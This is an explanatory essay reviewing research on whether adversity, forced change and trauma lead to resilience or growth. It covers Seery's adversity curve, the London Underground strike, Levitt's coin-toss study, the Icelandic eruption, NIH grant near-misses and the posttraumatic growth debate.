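Seery and colleagues compared the 194 people who reported no adverse events with those who reported two to four. The 194 were about as old, as likely to have a job and no more likely to live alone or never to have married. But they had lower incomes, were less often white, and scored lower on conscientiousness and emotional stability on a short personality questionnaire. The curves remained after the researchers adjusted for all of these factors. Low emotional stability is hard to interpret, because it could result from never having been toughened by adversity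 or be an independent reason for feeling worse.

Some of the 194 may not have told the researchers what had happened to them. It is a little odd that people with lower incomes reported fewer misfortunes. If 17 of the 194 had experienced serious adversity without reporting it, and were 1.5 standard deviations more distressed than the rest, they would raise the group's average distress by 0.13 standard deviations, which equals the whole advantage of moderate adversity for this outcome.

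### How well people report what happened to them

People's later reports of childhood maltreatment differ a great deal from records made at the time. In *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of childhood maltreatment differ?*, Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a study of 2,232 British twins. When the twins were between 5 and 12, interviewers questioned their caregivers and observed their homes. At 18, the twins answered a questionnaire about the same years. Agreement between the two sources was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

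Both the childhood records and the later interviews missed some maltreatment. Coleman and colleagues read the interviewers' notes on 66 of the twins whose two records differed most. Some had hidden abuse as children because the abuser threatened them. One said her mother pretended they were a perfect family when the study's visitors came, with affection and a hot dinner. Others left out maltreatment that researchers had recorded earlier, and the notes describe distress as one reason for not disclosing it. Reports of a parent's death are presumably much more reliable, and bereavements made up 39.5% of the events in the American study.

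Seery and colleagues reply that faulty recall would not produce their curve. If unhappy people remembered more misfortunes or exaggerated them, the people reporting no events should be the happiest, but they did worse than those reporting a few. This reply addresses exaggeration, but not people who find their past too painful to report. Such people would be counted in the group with no adversity and make it look worse off. The results on recent events are less open to this objection, because that analysis allowed for how each person was doing beforehand.

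### Not every hardship toughens

A count of adverse events treats a flood, a divorce and a rape as one event each. Seery and colleagues defend this by arguing that judging severity is hard to separate from how well someone coped, which is what they wanted to explain. They also cite research in which the kind of event made a large difference. Living through one flood or earthquake can soften the effects of another, and a second divorce does less damage to life satisfaction than the first, but repeated unemployment does more damage each time.

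*Child maltreatment and resilience in adulthood* (2025), which covers 203 studies and 145,317 adults, found mostly small negative correlations between child abuse or neglect and adult resilience. The negative correlations were strongest for emotional abuse and neglect. Chronic stress also seems unlikely to build resilience. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* (2018) found no benefit from moderate adversity, and for chronic stress it found only a linear relationship, in which more stress was associated with worse health and well-being.

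Bereavement may be different. *Measuring Resilience in Adult Women Using the 10-Items Connor-Davidson Resilience Scale (CD-RISC)* reports that, among women who had suddenly lost someone close, 46.8% were in the top third for self-rated resilience and only 11.4% were in the bottom third. Women who had recently had cancer were no more resilient than women without any trauma. But the women with cancer had about two years to recover on average, and those with other traumas about 23, which could explain the difference.

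Children who seem unharmed by adversity may still do worse as adults. *Resilience Isn’t Found in Trauma* (2023), an editorial in the American Journal of Psychiatry, discusses a study by Copeland and colleagues of children who had no psychiatric symptoms despite serious adversity. As adults, they did as well as other people on crime, drug use and social functioning, but they had a higher risk of emotional disorders and worse health, finances and education. A two-year follow-up like Seery's could easily miss such effects.

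The editorial suggests that people may become more resilient through challenges that are stressful but not traumatic, such as a hard mathematics course or training for a marathon. This is plausible, and such challenges fit Dienstbier's theory better than abuse or poverty do. But most of the editorial's examples are things people choose to do, and a chosen difficulty is not a hardship as defined here. Marta's year falls between chosen difficulty and trauma, since it was not traumatic but she was not free to leave.

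### Ice water, examinations and monkeys

Seery and other colleagues later tested how people react to stress in the laboratory. The earlier study had measured people's general mental health and well-being some months after new misfortunes, whereas a laboratory study can measure how people react to the same stressor as it happens. *An upside to adversity* (2013) describes two such studies. In one, people kept a hand in painfully cold water (a cold pressor task). In the other, they took a test while the researchers recorded their bodily reactions. People with a moderate number of past adversities responded less negatively to the pain than people with none or many. During the test, they also showed more of the bodily pattern that psychologists associate with seeing a task as a challenge rather than a threat.

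These results make it harder to attribute the whole effect to how people talk about their troubles. They provide little evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled the ice water test but not how much adversity the participants had been through.

With animals, researchers can control the early adversity too. Seery and colleagues cite experiments in which young monkeys that faced an intermittent stressor later coped better with unfamiliar ones than monkeys that had not. *When Does Stress Build Strength?* (2026), a review, reports similar findings for moderate early stress in other mammals and in birds. This is the best evidence that moderate early adversity can increase later resilience. However, the monkeys had breaks from the stressor, which people going through a hardship such as divorce may not get.

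In another experiment, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water were later less fearful and explored more than monkeys without that control. They gained this confidence without any additional hardship. If control matters as much to humans, forcing someone to stay in a hard situation may remove some of its benefit.

### Later attempts to find the curve

*Steeling or Sensitizing?* (Kok, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) is probably the largest test to separate changes within a person from differences between people. It followed 2,069 Dutch adults, aged 55 to 84 at the start, for up to 16 years. As negative events accumulated in a person's life, each new set had a smaller effect on depressive symptoms, as the theory predicts. But the accumulated events also raised symptoms in their own right.

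Earlier events raise depressive symptoms more than they dampen the reaction to new events. According to the study's estimates, three or more new events raise symptoms by about 0.52 standard deviations in someone with two earlier events, and by only 0.22 in someone with seven. But the five additional earlier events have already raised the second person's symptoms by 0.60, so that person is more depressed than the first both before and after the new events.

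The method may explain part of the smaller reaction. Kok and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the symptom scores, on which a rise from 10 to 15 points counts for less than a rise from 5 to 10. The same increase in points therefore looks like a smaller reaction in people who had more symptoms to begin with. They found no sign of the U-shaped pattern in Seery's results, but they would have had difficulty detecting one, because most people in their late sixties have already lost a parent and few participants can have had no adverse events.

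Studies of children have given mixed results. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* (2025) describes a study in which moderate difficulties with parenting were associated with the fewest symptoms, but only when the same person reported on both the parenting and the child. In another, moderate parenting stress was associated with the lowest distress at the time but did not predict lower distress later. A third found a curved relationship with two bends instead of one. *Heterogeneity of resilience and the curvilinear relationship between childhood trauma and resilience* (2023) also found two bends, in people with schizophrenia, and notes that findings differ on where the beneficial range ends.

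Supporters of the curve view the evidence more favourably. *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* (2024) says that later research has largely supported it, and cites a study of breast cancer survivors among others. Chen, Ma and Gan (2026) combined 23 studies with a total of 31,422 participants in *The curvilinear relationship between stress and mental health*. The straight-line correlation between stress and mental health was −0.173, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between people in mental health. The squared term, which measures the curvature, was −0.053 and accounted for about 0.3%. Chen and colleagues call this preliminary evidence for a curve, but emphasise that the straight-line relationship dominates and that results varied widely between studies.

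Even that may overstate the evidence for a U-shape. A negative squared term would be expected if mental health first improved with stress and then declined, but also if stress did little harm at first and more and more later, as in the example of the five scores. Pooling squared terms from 23 studies estimates the bend more precisely, but it doesn't establish that the relationship changes direction.

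### Adding a hardship to one life

The curve comes from comparing different people, so it can't show how another hardship would affect any one of them. If Marta had been through one serious misfortune by the age of seventeen, her parents might place her to the left of the turning point, but they couldn't conclude from the curve that a brutal year at the college would do her good. A design like the Turnaway Study's would better test whether the hardship itself helps.

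The parents would also need to know whether Marta would cope, because under the theory, she would benefit only if she did. The average for people with two events includes some who coped well and some who didn't. Even if the whole difference were causal, she could expect an improvement of at most 0.13 to 0.29 standard deviations, and she would have to go through a year of misery with some risk of lasting harm. Seery and colleagues warn against reading their results as an endorsement of deliberate exposure to trauma.

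None of these studies measured whether people were glad of what had happened to them. Someone whose father died when she was twelve may be calmer in a crisis at forty than friends who have never lost anyone, but she would probably give up that calm to have had her father for longer.

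## When people are forced into a change they would have avoided

A hardship can also do someone good without making her more resilient. People tend to stay with what they know, so they may not learn that something else would suit them better until they are forced to try it. If Marta discovered her talent for running a kitchen this way, she mainly gained knowledge about herself from the catering college.

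If people stick with a forced change once they are free to go back, that is a good sign that they have found they prefer it.

### Commuters who could go back

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Every station was open again by that Friday. Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to see who went back to their old route (*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, 2015).

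The researchers followed 18,113 people who took the Underground every normal weekday morning for four weeks. Of these, 6,946 had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Some people change their route in any given week, so the researchers compared commuters whose journey had changed during the strike with those whose journey had not. A week after the strike, the first group was 5.4 percentage points more likely to be taking a different route.

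That is the highest of their estimates. It counts everyone who travelled differently during the strike, and some of them may be people who change routes readily, strike or no strike. When the researchers compared people whose own station had closed with everyone else, the difference was 2.6 points. They consider this too low, because many people in the comparison group would have had to change trains at a closed station. Their lowest estimate, based on unusual journey times, was 1.2 points. However, the data leave out anyone who tried cycling during the strike and never came back to the Underground.

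Perhaps 1 to 5 percent of disrupted commuters found a route they preferred. The rest were only delayed, by an average of four and a half minutes per journey.

One reason the switchers had not already found the better route seems to be the Underground map, which badly distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square stations are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. In most of the comparisons, the strike changed more people's routes in areas where the map is more distorted. It also appeared to do more to change the habits of people on slow lines.

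They might also have had a good reason not to look. Trying a new route has a cost, such as the risk of arriving late, and it makes sense to try one only if

cost of trying < expected gain over the present route

The expected gain from trying a new route is the sum of each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. A worse route adds nothing, because the commuter can go back to the old one the next day. Larcom and colleagues estimate that the disrupted commuters afterwards saved about 40 seconds a day on average, counting those who saved nothing, and that this is worth about £380 over four years. Never experimenting would be justified only if one morning's trial cost more than that, which they find implausible. In the published version, they conclude a little more cautiously that search costs alone probably don't explain the behaviour.

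The £380 depends on a survey-based estimate of how much commuting lowers people's satisfaction with life. The 40 seconds may also be too high, since the records stop at the ticket gate, and someone who now gets off a stop early and walks appears to have a shorter journey. But if the 40-second figure is right, the disrupted commuters as a group made up for their lost time, an average of 18 minutes each, within 27 working days. However, the gains went to a few people, and the others were not compensated for the time they lost.

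### What a changed habit can show

The commuters' later journeys are evidence of a benefit, and in some ways better evidence than people's own reports. A commuter who keeps to a worse route loses time every morning, so she has a reason to choose well. She also doesn't have to remember how she felt before the strike, and she isn't tempted to give an interviewer an answer that sounds good.

Her behaviour counts as evidence only because her old route was open again. Even then, it shows only that she prefers the new route from now on, just as the disabled activists' willingness to refuse a cure shows only a preference about their future. She could keep the new route for years and still wish the strike had never happened, perhaps because it made her miss a job interview. Nobody asked the commuters whether they were glad of the strike.

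### Undecided people and a coin

In *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt describes a website where people who couldn't make up their minds let a simulated coin toss decide for them. Their decisions ranged from quitting a job or leaving a partner to dyeing their hair. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months later about any changes they had made.

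For important decisions, people whose coin toss came up for change were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those whose toss came up against it. Six months later, people who had made an important change were about one point happier, on a scale from 1 to 10, than those who hadn't. But people who make a change, such as quitting a job, may differ in many other ways from those who don't, so Levitt also compared people by the result of their toss, which was random.

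His estimates imply that, six months after the toss, people assigned by the coin to make an important change were about 0.24 points happier on average than those assigned to carry on as before. If the whole difference came from the 11.2% who changed because of the coin, they gained an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.15 points, which is a very large effect. But dividing by 0.112 also multiplies any error by about nine. For instance, if being told to stay in a job they dislike makes people slightly less happy, that alone could produce a large apparent benefit from quitting.

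The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. Levitt's estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is implausibly large on a scale that spans only nine. At two months, the gain from important changes was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

The published version, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020), includes answers that come closer to gladness. It reports that people whose coin toss came up for change were substantially more likely to say that they had decided correctly and would decide the same way again. This was true across all the decisions, including the less important ones. It may be partly because people tend to like what they cannot change. Someone who has quit a job usually can't get it back, while someone who stayed can still leave.

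Levitt's results are averages, so they can't show what share of people benefited, and some of those who made a change because of the coin toss may have regretted it badly. The publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), quotes his rule of thumb that anyone who cannot decide should choose the change. It also reports that people whose coin toss came up for change were happier on virtually every question. The article reports this for people who made a change, however their coin landed, so the difference could reflect who chose to change rather than the effect of changing.

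The people who tossed the coin were undecided, so the change was not a hardship in the sense used here. Their experience is informative about divorce only for someone who is similarly torn, not for someone happily married. Marta's parents would have trouble citing the study in their favour. She wanted to quit in November and they made her stay, so the result, if it applied to her at all, would be a reason to sign the form.

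### Islanders whose homes were under lava

In January 1973 a volcano erupted beside a prosperous fishing town of 5,200 people on Iceland's Westman Islands. Everyone left within hours. Over the next five months, lava and ash destroyed about 30% of the homes. In *The Gift of Moving*, Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2017) treat the lava's path as close to random and use tax records to follow the residents for decades.

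By the end of 1975, 42% of the people who had lost their homes to the lava had not returned, compared with 27% of the people whose homes survived. About 15 in every hundred of those who lost their homes therefore stayed away because of the loss. The rest would have stayed away anyway, or came back despite it.

The researchers estimate that moving raised the earnings of those who were under 25 at the time by about $27,000 a year, almost as much as the comparison group earned in total, and added almost four years to their education. As in Levitt's study, they attribute the whole difference between the groups to the people whose decision changed, who were 15 in a hundred here. Averaged over all the young people who lost their homes, the gain would be about $4,000 a year. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022), the published version, emphasises that the estimates for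 children are large but statistically quite uncertain.

Their parents did not see the same gain. People over 25 who moved earned slightly less afterwards, though this could be due to chance. The government had also paid owners the replacement value of their houses and land, so the families lost less than people usually do in a disaster.

The children's large gains are surprising because the island was one of the richest towns in Iceland, and most who left went somewhere with lower average incomes. Nakamura and colleagues think the town was an excellent place for people who were good at fishing but offered little to those with other talents. On this account, the eruption helped a child suited to law, for example, by forcing her out of a town where she would otherwise have been stuck. Families who left because of the lava were more likely than others to be highly educated, which fits this explanation.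 The explanation also means that the children of families who went back might have gained little from moving, or even lost by it.

These people could return to the island, but their houses were under lava. Staying away therefore doesn't show that they preferred their new lives, as sticking with the change would for the commuters. The evidence of a benefit comes from their earnings and schooling, and those who moved were also less likely to die before 50 and more likely to marry. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they were glad. A mother might be glad of the eruption because of what it did for her children, even though she lost money by moving, while her daughter might earn well as a lawyer in Reykjavik and still wish she had grown up on the island.

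### Scientists who just missed a grant

Rejection can force a change too. In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who fell just below the funding threshold for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who came in just above it. There were 623 near misses and 561 narrow wins, according to LifeLabs Learning's *Does failure make you stronger?*. The two groups had been about equally promising, but the narrow winners received grants worth $1.3 million on average.

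For scientists seeking NIH funding, a single near miss predicted more than a 10% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. Yet the near-miss group was more likely to publish highly cited papers over the next five years, according to Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run*.

Those two results may be connected. Suppose two groups of 100 scientists are equally good, but one group is rejected and ten of its members give up. If none of those ten would ever have written a hit paper, the remaining 90 will average about 11% more hits per person than the other group, although nobody has improved. In their abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2019), the researchers conclude that such dropouts don't seem to explain all of the advantage, and that the setback appears to have improved the work of those who persevered.

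Even if that is right, the rejected scientists may not have discovered a better topic. They may just have worked harder or become tougher. Hit papers also benefit science as much as they benefit the person who writes them. A scientist could publish several and still think they weren't worth the years without a grant.

The scientists who disappeared are the most obvious losers, although the study can't show how their lives went. Some may have left research altogether, and others may have found work that suited them better. For that second group, the rejection would have forced the kind of discovery Marta might have made, yet they would still count as losses in a tally of hit papers. This evidence also comes from professional records, not from asking people whether they were glad.

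### Satisfaction can move the other way

The people described so far who benefited had no obvious reason to deny it. But people can benefit from something while believing that it isn't working.

In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the same material, with the same handouts, in large introductory physics courses at an American university. One was a lecture by an experienced and highly rated instructor, and the other was an "active" class, in which students worked in groups and received feedback. The researchers assigned students at random, and each student took one class of each kind, as meristem's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* explains. Students did better on tests after the active class, but said in surveys that they thought they had learned more from the lecture.

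The extra mental effort was part of the reason, because students seem to have taken it as a sign that they were learning badly, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method*. The Hechinger Report's *Proof Points* describes interviews in which some students complained that the active classes felt disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

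These are averages, so some students may have learned more from the lecture. The researchers also asked students how much they felt they had learned, not whether they were glad of the class. Over a whole semester, students can discover the value of active classes for themselves, so many may have changed their minds later. The study does show that disliking a demanding class while taking it is weak evidence that the class isn't working. Marta's parents might take a little comfort from that, but only a little, because the active classes were carefully designed to teach physics, and a fourteen-hour day with a shouting chef can feel hard without teaching anyone much.

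Three studies in Bianchi's *The Bright Side of Bad Times* (2013) found that well-educated people who had entered the workforce in a bad economy were more satisfied with their jobs than those who had entered in a good one. The difference remained after she accounted for industry and occupation. Emory University's *Recession graduates happier in long run, study finds* (2013) adds that recession graduates were typically more pleased with their jobs even decades later.

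*Worse Off But Happier* (Bianchi, 2012) cites findings by economists that people who graduate in recessions earn less and hold less prestigious jobs, even decades after they start work. The economists Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter have since found lower earnings and higher mortality among Americans who started their working lives in a recession.

One explanation is that these graduates compare their jobs with a worse alternative. Someone who remembers friends with good degrees and no work may feel lucky to have her job, whereas someone who graduated in a boom may think of the better offer she turned down. A later study by Bianchi and colleagues, using surveys that followed the same people from 1991 to 2013, gives this some support. It found that people were more satisfied with their jobs when the economy was doing badly, even after adjusting for income. According to Goizueta Business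 School's *Ask an Expert*, the analysis included only people who stayed in work, so the people hurt most by the downturns could not lower the average.

The results on satisfaction and mortality don't come from the same people. Bianchi studied well-educated graduates, while Schwandt and von Wachter's results also cover people who left education much earlier, so the people who died younger may not have been the ones who liked their jobs. The findings on satisfaction and earnings are easier to compare, because the earnings research Bianchi cites is also about graduates. A recession can apparently leave graduates poorer for decades but more content with their work.

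For some graduates, enjoying their job for thirty years may outweigh the lost pay. But Bianchi asked people about their jobs, and someone can like her job without being glad that she graduated in a recession. She may like it because she compares it with unemployment rather than with the job she would have had in a better year.

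## Posttraumatic growth and the dispute over whether it is real

People who have survived cancer, an assault or the death of a child often say that the experience made them better people. Posttraumatic growth is positive psychological change that follows the struggle with a traumatic event. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun, psychologists at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, introduced the term in 1996 along with a questionnaire for measuring it, and hundreds of papers on the subject have followed. Psychologists agree that many survivors report growth but disagree about whether the reports are true.

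### Shaken beliefs and rebuilding

People rely on assumptions they rarely examine, for example that the world is fairly safe and that they have some control over what happens to them. In *Posttraumatic Growth*, Tedeschi and Calhoun (2004) compare trauma to an earthquake because it can severely damage or destroy these assumptions.

Suppose a man believes that careful drivers don't get hurt, and then a lorry runs a red light and kills his wife, a careful driver. For weeks, he can't stop picturing the crash. If other people support him and the distress becomes bearable, he gradually starts to think about it deliberately, asking how it could have happened and what to do with his life now. He gives up goals that are no longer possible, such as the retirement they had planned, and replaces his old beliefs with ones that allow for such events. Tedeschi and Calhoun think the new beliefs are harder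 to shatter, just as a town can rebuild more sturdily after an earthquake by learning from the buildings that stayed up. They say that survivors experience the result as growth.

In this model, growth comes from struggling with the event, not from the event itself. An event that hardly disturbs someone's beliefs shouldn't produce growth, because it leaves them nothing to rebuild. Survivors may grow while still in distress, and some lasting distress may even help, because it keeps them thinking. Resilient people, who function well throughout a crisis, may grow little or not at all, much as someone who is already very fit gains little from more exercise. People with few resources may be too overwhelmed to benefit.

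Growth also has to take people beyond where they started. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018), in *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, imagine a father who loses his only child to leukaemia and withdraws from his partner and friends. If he later restores these relationships to what they were, he has recovered, but he has grown only if they become closer than before. Not every good consequence counts as growth. Calhoun and Tedeschi (2004), in *The Foundations of Posttraumatic Growth*, give the example of a widow who receives a large life insurance payment, which may help her family but doesn't change her as a person.

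### What one answer requires

Tedeschi and Calhoun's Posttraumatic Growth Inventory is a questionnaire of 21 statements about positive changes, grouped into five domains. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (they did not experience the change as a result of the crisis) to 5 (they experienced it to a very great degree), so the total can range from 0 to 105.

| Domain | Statements | Kind of change |
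|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 7 | Feeling closer to other people and more compassionate |
| New possibilities | 5 | Finding new interests or a new path in life |
| Personal strength | 4 | Feeling more able to handle difficulties |
| Appreciation of life | 3 | Enjoying small things more and changing priorities |
| Spiritual change | 2 | Having a stronger faith or a deeper spiritual life |

Researchers ask survivors of a disaster how far they agree that, as a result of it, they have "a greater sense of closeness with others". Mangelsdorf and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Eranda Jayawickreme and Laura Blackie, describe what survivors must do to answer accurately. A woman who lost her house to a flood three years ago, for example, would have to judge how close she feels to people now, remember how close she felt before the flood, work out the difference, and decide how much of it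 the flood caused.

A flood survivor who is asked how much closer she feels to others because of the flood could go wrong at any step in working out her answer. Suppose her closeness is 7 out of 10 now and was 6 before the flood, but she remembers it as 4. She will think it has risen by three points when it has risen by one. Her sister has also moved back to town since the flood, and this alone would have raised it by a point. The right answer is therefore 0, but she may well circle a 3. The last step is the hardest, because she has to estimate how close she would feel to others if the flood had not happened.

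People may not even attempt the calculation. Boals, Griffith and Park (2022) argued in a conference talk, *Respondents Do Not Do the Necessary Cognitive Work*, that they don't, even when researchers coach them. Respondents may instead answer based on how close they feel to others now.

### How many people report growth

A majority of survivors usually report growth. Mangelsdorf and colleagues cite a review in which the share ranged from 58% to 83%. In *Prior Adversity and Current Functioning Difficulties Predict Likelihood of Meeting the Criteria*, Dale, Dana and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,112 adults who said an earlier adversity, such as childhood abuse or a serious illness, had affected them. Of these, 62.97% scored above the study's cutoff for growth, and 31.30% met the criteria for posttraumatic stress disorder.

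The first figure depends on where researchers put the cutoff. Dale and colleagues counted a total of 46 or more as growth. That is an average of about 2.2 per statement, slightly below the middle of the scale. In *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma*, Gendre, Soubelet and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for moderate to high growth at 63, an average of 3 per statement. Neither of Dale and colleagues' percentages is a base rate for everyone who goes through adversity. They recruited mainly through social media and email lists, more than half of the participants had a graduate degree, and they excluded anyone who said no adversity had affected them.

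Reporting growth had little to do with being well. By the published percentages, about 30% of the people above the growth cutoff had posttraumatic stress disorder, compared with about 34% of those below it, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Tedeschi and Calhoun's expectation that growth and distress coexist, but we would also see it if the inventory didn't measure any improvement in how people are doing.

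The best predictor of passing the growth cutoff was having fewer negative beliefs about the world, such as that other people can't be trusted. Perhaps these people had rebuilt their positive beliefs after a trauma, as the model predicts, or perhaps they had never lost them. Dale and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't tell which was true.

### Testing the reports against earlier scores

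To find out whether people who report growth have really changed, researchers need scores from before the trauma. They can't know in advance who will experience trauma, so they often question a large group of students, question them again some weeks later, and pick out those who had a traumatic experience in between. They can then compare perceived growth, the change people say they underwent, with measured growth, the difference between their scores before and after the event. If people's reports are accurate, those who report the most growth should also have improved the most.

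Frazier and colleagues ran such a test in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009). They questioned undergraduates twice, two months apart, and 122 students reported a traumatic event in between. These students' scores on the inventory were generally unrelated to the growth measured between the two questionnaires, and spirituality was the only domain in which the two were significantly related. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed since the first questionnaire, whereas those with more measured growth had become less distressed.

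In *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019) repeated the comparison with 64 students who had a traumatic experience during a semester. The students also completed a version of the inventory about their current state at the start and end of the semester. Their average fell from about 96 to 91, so as a group they had not grown. Yet on the standard inventory they reported some growth, averaging 38 points. The correlation between perceived and measured growth was −0.22. Accurate reports would have produced a positive correlation, but this one is weak enough that it could be chance.

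Bad memory doesn't seem to be the main reason. At the end of the semester, the students also rated how things had stood at the start, and their average rating was 94, close to the original 96. Subtracting this remembered score from the current one gives the change implied by their own ratings, which was a slight decline. This implied change correlated fairly strongly with measured growth (0.67, partly because both calculations use the same final score), but it had no positive relation to their answers on the standard inventory. The students knew roughly how they had been before and how they were now, but apparently did not use this knowledge when they rated their growth on the inventory.

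As in the earlier study, students who reported more growth had become more distressed, with a correlation of 0.43. Frazier and colleagues had also found that people who cope by looking for the positive side report more growth, but Boals and colleagues found no such relation. In their study, students who had said at the start that they coped by avoiding problems later reported more growth instead.

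Owenz and Fowers (2019), in *Perceived post-traumatic growth may not reflect actual positive change*, recruited 599 students who were in a relationship, 100 of whom broke up during the semester. According to Jarrett (2022), in *New findings suggest post-traumatic growth may often be illusory*, the students who broke up showed no measured growth and did no better than those who were still with their partners. But they felt that the break-up had changed them for the better, especially if they were optimists or had found it very distressing.

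Some people may still have grown. An average change of zero can include people who improved and others who got worse by the same amount, and the individual changes that Boals and colleagues measured varied widely. Owenz and Fowers accept that some people may grow, though they think most don't. But the results show that students' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had grown.

### What 122 studies found together

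Mangelsdorf and colleagues combined 122 studies that followed people over time, with 98,436 participants in total. They left out any measure that asked people to estimate their own change. In studies that began before the event, people's self-esteem, relationships and sense of control over their lives improved. Relationships got worse at first, then became better than they had been before the event. Meaning and spirituality did not improve.

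Hardship may not have caused these improvements. The same improvements followed happy events, such as having a child or starting a job, and Mangelsdorf and colleagues found no general evidence that negative events had a stronger effect. Most of the studies with a control group also found no significant difference between people who had been through the event and those who had not. Many of the participants might have improved anyway as they got older, as Marta would have between seventeen and thirty.

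The averages may also overstate how well people fared. In studies of cancer and other life-threatening illnesses, most people who dropped out did so because they had become much sicker or died, so the later scores come from those who were doing better.

However, the meta-analysis could not test every kind of growth, because Mangelsdorf and colleagues found few or no suitable studies of personal strength or changed priorities. Many survivors describe changed priorities. Tedeschi and Calhoun quote Sally Walker, a geology professor who survived an air crash that killed 83 people. When she got home, she said, "the sky was brighter", and she noticed the texture of the pavement. There is hardly any before-and-after evidence for or against the kinds of change that people like her describe.

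### The case that genuine growth is rare

Boals (2023), in *Illusory posttraumatic growth is common, but genuine posttraumatic growth is rare*, argues that most of the growth people report is an illusion, which is a stronger claim than that their reports are unreliable. The before-and-after studies are an important part of the case, as is the difficulty of answering the inventory accurately. People may also believe they have grown because the belief is comforting or because their culture expects a story of recovery.

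Another argument is that perceived growth is only weakly related to mental health. If trauma had really given people closer relationships and more confidence, one would expect them to feel better. *No pain, no gain* (2019) followed bereaved people for six months and found that those who reported more growth at the start had neither more nor fewer symptoms later. In *Trauma and posttraumatic growth in cancer*, a study of women with early-stage breast cancer, scores on a ten-item version of the inventory had no significant relation to mood or quality of life. The researchers warn that the sample may have been too small or too uniform to reveal a relation.

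I find this argument weaker than the comparison with earlier scores. Calhoun and Tedeschi reply that well-being and distress are not all that matters in living well, and a mother who has become wiser and kinder since her child's death may be no happier for it. Her growth would be real, but a questionnaire about mood would not measure it.

Lasting changes in personality also seem to be uncommon. *Post-Traumatic Growth Across Partners and in Relationships*, a dissertation based on samples followed over time in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, found that negative life events were only occasionally associated with improvements such as becoming more agreeable or less anxious.

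### What the model's defenders reply

Defenders of the inventory have published a reply to an earlier critique by Jayawickreme and Blackie. According to a summary by Boulder Crest, a charity for veterans and emergency workers, they argue that the critique relied heavily on one problematic study and that the evidence for the inventory is stronger than the evidence against it. The first objection is weaker now because two other groups, Boals and colleagues and Owenz and Fowers, have since found similar results with different students.

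Calhoun and Tedeschi also point out that friends and relatives tend to confirm survivors' reports of growth, and that people who try to make a good impression do not score higher on the inventory. These findings make deliberate exaggeration unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against sincere mistakes. A husband may think cancer has made his wife stronger partly because she told him so, and nobody else can easily see whether she enjoys her breakfast more than she used to.

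A more serious objection to the before-and-after studies is that the events in them were too mild. In UNC Charlotte's *Research Illuminates How Trauma Can Lead to Growth* (2017), Calhoun says an event has to shake the foundations of someone's understanding of the world before growth becomes possible. Most students expect that a relationship may end, so a break-up may leave their view of the world intact. The students rated their distress about as high as survivors of natural disasters do, but people can be very upset without losing their basic beliefs. The study by Boals and colleagues partly answers this objection because it included assaults, accidents and natural disasters. But there were only a few of each, and 20 of the 64 events were classed as "other".

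The studies were also short. If rebuilding one's beliefs takes many months, as Tedeschi and Calhoun think it often does, a study that ends after a semester will miss most of the growth. That criticism is fair, but it also counts against the inventory, because the students were already reporting growth after a few weeks. If real growth could not have happened by then, the inventory was measuring something else.

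Calhoun and Tedeschi describe a surfer who drifted at sea for 18 hours and said, within hours of his rescue, that his priorities had changed and it was like a new start. They accept that he might later see this as the euphoria of being rescued, but suggest that he might also go home, work harder on his marriage, and so make the claim true. An early report of growth could then cause later growth even if the report was inaccurate when made. Calhoun and Tedeschi cite a study of people with HIV that gives a little evidence for this, since reported growth tended to come before improvements in health-related behaviour.

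Defenders can also object that Frazier and colleagues measured perceived growth with the inventory and measured growth with other scales covering roughly the same domains, so the results may disagree because the scales ask about different things. Critics have largely answered this objection. Boals and colleagues, and Owenz and Fowers, reworded the inventory's own content to ask about the present and still found no match between measured and perceived growth.

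### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Gendre and colleagues avoided the problems of mild events and short intervals by studying 244 French adults who had been exposed to death, serious injury or sexual violence, on average about nine years earlier. The participants answered up to three questionnaires over a year. The researchers sorted them into a "constructive" group (25%), a "struggling" group (45.5%) and a group with no growth (29.5%). As Tedeschi and Calhoun would predict, people were more likely to be in the no-growth group if the event had challenged their core beliefs less.

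But Gendre and colleagues had no scores from before the trauma, and they acknowledge that studies like theirs can't determine whether anyone's functioning improved. The "constructive" group consists of people who report growth and seem to be coping well, and some of them may have been coping just as well before. Those who left after the first questionnaire also had more symptoms and less support than those who stayed, so the sample had lost some of the people who were worst off.

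Most of the studies that can measure change are short and cover few severe traumas, and this study, which looked at severe traumas years after the event, can't measure it. Critics have shown that people's reports of growth are unreliable, at least in the first months. Hardly anyone has tested whether growth after the worst events is rare in the long run, so critics haven't shown that it is. Defenders have shown that people report growth in the circumstances the model predicts, but not that the reports are accurate.

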